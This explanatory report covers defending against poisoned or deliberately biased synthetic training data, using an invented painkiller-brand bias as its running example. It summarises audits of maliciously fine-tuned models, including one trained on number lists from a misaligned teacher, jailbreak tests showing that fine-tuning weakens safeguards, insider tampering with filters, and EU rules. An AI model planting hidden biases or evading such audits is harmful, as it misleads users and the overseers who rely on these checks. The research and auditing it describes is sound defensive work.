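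The method needs the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities. Customers who can use a model only through a company's website or programming interface may not have these. Talaei and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for biases that change a model in many different ways, such as political framing or demographic stereotypes, which they left for later work. A preference for one painkiller closely resembles the Fanta case, so the method would probably catch this kind of bias best.

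### Auditing the data and the model together

A developer who trains a model has both the dataset and the model from before training, which most outside auditors lack. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gave an AI auditor access to both. The auditor could read the data, question the model before and after training, and run a test of harmful requests before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. The paper reports 20 audits of each of eight maliciously trained models and five harmless ones. One of the malicious models had been trained on lists of numbers generated by a misaligned teacher model.

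| What the auditor could use | Malicious models caught, no false alarms | Malicious models caught, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless. Reading the data helped much more when the auditor could test its suspicions, for example by adding a suspected trigger to each harmful request. The number lists were among the cases hard to recognise from the data alone, since a few records give no hint of harm.

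The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, detection with all the tools fell to 6.2%, while detection with the simpler combination in the fourth row was still 45.3%. The simpler combination looks like the safer choice until both are tested on many more harmless models.

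Most of these attacks aimed to make a model comply with dangerous requests, so an auditor could look for a clear sign that the attack had worked. A preference for one painkiller offers no such sign, so detection rates could well be lower. Even with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, if one dataset in 1,000 carried a planted bias, only about one flag in 19 would be correct. A developer would need some other way to confirm a flag before discarding a supplier's data.

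## Provenance, documentation and rules for generated data

If only about one flag in 19 is correct, a developer needs more evidence before rejecting a supplier's data. Some of that evidence can come from provenance, the record of which model, prompt, filter and person produced a piece of data. Keeping this record takes little effort during production, but reconstructing it later may be impossible because people revise prompts and suppliers retire old models.

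### A record for the medicine dataset

The table shows what a usable record might contain for an invented dataset that includes the warfarin question and others about painkillers.

| Entry | What to keep | A failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Exact version, settings and dates of use | Answers from a version that later proved faulty |
| System prompt | Full text, with every revision | An instruction to favour one brand |
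| Seed source | Where the starting questions came from | Questions chosen to suit one brand |
| Filters | The rules and the records they removed | A filter that discards rival brands |
| Judge model | Version and instructions | A judge from the teacher's own family |
| Human reviewer | Who read which records, and their verdicts | Answers that nobody read |
| Hash | One for the data at each stage | Records changed after that stage |

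A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same hash. Anyone can therefore check a file for changes by recalculating its hash and comparing it with the recorded one. This detects only changes made after the hash was first calculated. It also requires a copy of the hash that the people handling the data can't edit, since they could otherwise replace both the file and its hash without being detected.

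Suppose a pharmacist finds the bad warfarin answer a month after training. The developer can use the record to identify the teacher version and prompt that produced it, then find every other dataset made with them and check the blood thinner questions there too.

The record also lets someone else repeat the process. Suppose the dataset recommends one brand of painkiller in half of its answers, although two others are equally suitable. Running the recorded teacher, prompt and filters on 300 similar questions should produce about 150 answers that recommend that brand. If only about 100 do, something missing from the record, such as an extra filter, probably caused the difference.

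If the teacher itself is biased toward the brand, the repeat will give about 150 again. Every entry in the record will be true and every hash will match. Detecting the bias therefore requires testing the teacher, because an accurate record looks the same whether the teacher is biased or fair.

### How practitioners document and check their data

Few developers seem to keep records this complete. Kapania and colleagues interviewed 10 specialists in responsible AI and 19 people building generative models or products. Participants rarely prioritized documentation, and some thought their code or prompts were documentation enough. One described several failed attempts to document synthetic data better, which had not suited the team's pace.

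The most common check was to read some of the output, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One practitioner did this every few weeks and often found that the model had not followed its prompt. It was hard to keep results consistent when different team members did the reading. A few teams ran small studies with experts such as doctors. Another team relied on the generating model's own confidence and counted outputs that scored above 90% as high quality, though the practitioner from that team recognised that this was circular.

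One team generating prompts about social and cultural identity found that all the responses were about tacos, because a fault in the process kept inserting the same example, which mentioned Mexican food. That error was obvious, but an inserted example that slightly favoured one painkiller would be much harder to spot in the responses. It would be easy to find in a record of the full prompts.

Participants in a study by Kapania and colleagues usually chose a teacher model because it was available within their organisation or because it was the newest. They also described pressure to generate data quickly and validate it later. Kapania and colleagues recommend recording which model was chosen and why, and ask how to capture prompt revisions and rejected examples.

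The interviews date from 2024, so current practice may be better. Kapania and colleagues also cite a study at Google that found teams using "super-golden" datasets, which experts create and evaluate rigorously, so teams do check at least some selected data carefully.

### Auditing the teacher before it writes

An accurate provenance record can still fail to show a teacher model's bias, so a developer can look for that bias by auditing the teacher before generating any data. One audit covers every answer the teacher will later write, and rejecting a teacher at this stage wastes far less work than discarding a finished dataset. The audit can also test the model directly, which may reveal a preference that checks on the data would miss.

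A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Fix the teacher's version, settings and system prompt.
2. Ask it several hundred questions on subjects where a bias would matter, in the same format as the real task, both with and without the system prompt.
3. Count patterns across the answers, and have an expert check a sample for false claims.
4. Repeat the audit whenever the supplier updates the model or someone changes the prompt.

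Testing with and without the system prompt helps distinguish a bias in the model from one in its instructions. The format matters because a model may behave differently when generating training data, as one model in AuditBench was built to do.

An audit also needs enough questions to reveal a small bias. A teacher that recommended one brand of painkiller in 40% of its answers, instead of a third, would seem fair to anyone who read only a handful of them. Over 450 questions, it would name the brand about 180 times instead of 150, a difference of three standard deviations. But the auditor still has to think of counting painkiller brands, so passing an audit is limited evidence that a teacher is unbiased.

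### Dividing control of prompts, filters and labels

An unbiased teacher model can still produce slanted data if someone changes the prompts, filters or labels. One safeguard is to make a different person responsible for each, much as companies have different employees approve and make payments. An insider who wanted the data to favour a particular painkiller would then have to get the change past colleagues or persuade them to help.

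This works only if people check one another's stages. The person who controls the filter could single-handedly carry out the selection that Aden-Ali and colleagues describe, using ordinary preference pairs that would look harmless to whoever manages the labels. Someone else should therefore approve each filtering rule, and at least one person should be able to read the whole record. If a brand appears in a third of the drafts but half of the filtered answers, that person knows to investigate the filter.

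Dividing control offers little protection against an owner who can direct everyone involved. It also takes staff time, which the participants in Kapania and colleagues' study were already short of. The case for dividing control rests mainly on reasoning about access, and experiments on poisoned data have not measured how much it helps.

### Using several teachers

Using several teachers limits the influence of any one of them. If one of four teachers always recommends the same painkiller and the others choose evenly among three, including that one, its share of the answers is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½, which is still a strong slant compared with the ⅓ expected from even choices. But if the record shows which teacher wrote each answer, comparing the teachers' answers will quickly show which teacher is unusual.

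Schaffelder and Gatt found that several teachers preserved more variety than one, and they also tested how this choice affects a student's safeguards. They took questions from Dolly, a public dataset with human answers, and generated one set of answers with a single Llama teacher and another with four models of similar size from different developers. They then fine-tuned two Llama students, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

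Using several teachers helped the students predict human writing. The smaller student's average perplexity on human answers fell from 8.3 to 6.9 with four small teachers, but rose to 11.0 with one.

The effect on safeguards was less reassuring. The researchers gave the students 1,120 harmful requests combined with known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. A judge model rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share rated 4 or 5.

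| Source of the training answers | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38% | 14% |
| People | 54% | 48% |
| One small teacher | 66% | 64% |
| Four small teachers | 59% | 40% |
| One medium-sized teacher | – | 22% |
| Four medium-sized teachers | – | 29% |
| One large teacher | – | 30% |
| Four large teachers | – | 51% |

Every kind of fine-tuning weakened the safeguards. Using more teachers reduced the damage when the teachers were small but increased it when they were larger. Students trained on generated answers gave seriously harmful responses to less than 8% of harmful requests made without the tricks. A developer who ran only that simpler test could have missed the problem.

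Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large teachers may give conflicting signals about what to refuse. But the single teacher was always a Llama, like the student, while the mixed sets included models from other families. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the number of teachers from that of their similarity to the student. The judge was the original version of the 70B student, and no humans checked its ratings. The gap between 30% and 51% is large enough to take seriously, but the one between 22% and 29% is less certain.

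This complicates the advice to choose a teacher from another model family. Hidden traits usually pass less easily between families, as the experiments on number lists showed. But answers from another family are less familiar to the student, and the developer may lack the access to audit another company's model thoroughly. An earlier version of the student is easier to audit but more likely to pass on whatever the audit misses. Either way, the developer should retest the student's safeguards after training.

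### Binding duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this record-keeping into law. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most assistants, must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment. In the section on synthetic data, a developer must state:

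- whether it, or someone acting for it, created data to train the model directly on another model's outputs, including through distillation or AI feedback;
- whether that data is text, images or something else;
- which models on the market generated the data, with links to their own summaries where available;
- information about any other models that generated it, including the developer's own unreleased ones.

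The links could help someone trace how a teacher model was trained, which a record of one dataset would not cover. But the template doesn't require developers to disclose prompts, filtering rules or the proportions of different sources. Developers report the total amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The section doesn't cover using AI to clean or enrich data, so developers might not mention a judge model that only discards records.

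Developers report public synthetic datasets in a different section, where they must name only those that exceed 3% of the combined size of all the public datasets used for that type of content. A dataset of 10 million tokens, about the size of Alpaca, could therefore go unnamed if the developer used more than about 330 million tokens of public text datasets.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

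Developers must also keep a more detailed technical file. According to *Annex XI*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the file covers the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained and selected it, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The file is closer to the record for the medicine dataset, but it isn't public. According to the *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice, the AI Office receives its part only on request. Companies that build products on the model should receive their part without asking.

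The act's strictest rules on data quality apply only to high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring and some medical devices. The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires these systems' training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must also document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, and look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article doesn't mention synthetic data, but its general wording would cover the warfarin record.

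These rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. The regulation also lets more developers process sensitive personal data, such as information about religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help a developer look for the kind of stereotype that Cho and colleagues planted, but it doesn't require anyone to look.

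### Voluntary codes and guidance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is optional, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the law, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code deals more directly with insiders than the public summary does. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code's measures include background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased models, and checks of training data for signs of tampering.

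In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers data poisoning. One simple measure it recommends is publishing hashes of datasets, so that people who download the data can check it for changes. This helps when an attacker alters a file after publication, but not when a poisoned teacher model generated the original data.

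*Challenges And Risks in Synthetic Data*, by GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, recommends tracking and validation systems, continuous human oversight and auditing with AI. Its discussion of deliberate misuse covers disinformation aimed at the public but not poisoned training data.

The agency warns against both copying unfair patterns and erasing informative ones. Past clinical trials often excluded women, so data that reproduces the imbalance may perpetuate it, while artificially balanced data may hide how little is known about women. The agency advises consulting subject experts and affected communities before deciding which patterns to keep. This advice can help a developer acting in good faith, who could ask pharmacists which differences between painkillers are real.

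### Would the rules reveal a developer's own bias?

Suppose a developer secretly trained its own unreleased teacher model to prefer one painkiller. The developer could truthfully report in its public summary that an in-house model had generated synthetic text, without mentioning the preference. The technical file would describe the developer's methods for detecting bias, but the developer chooses which biases to look for.

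Article 10 will go further once it applies. It will require developers to search for bias, which would clearly include a prejudice against Muslims learned by a system that screens job applicants. It probably would not include a preference for one of several equally suitable painkillers, because that harms neither health nor equal treatment. Developers would also carry out the search themselves, and a developer that had planted a bias would have little reason to search thoroughly.

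The AI Office's enforcement powers offer a better chance of discovery. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists requests for information and access to models among these powers. Investigators could then count brand recommendations themselves and compare the technical file with the developer's internal records. They would first need a reason to ask about painkillers, such as a complaint from a rival manufacturer or a tip from an employee.
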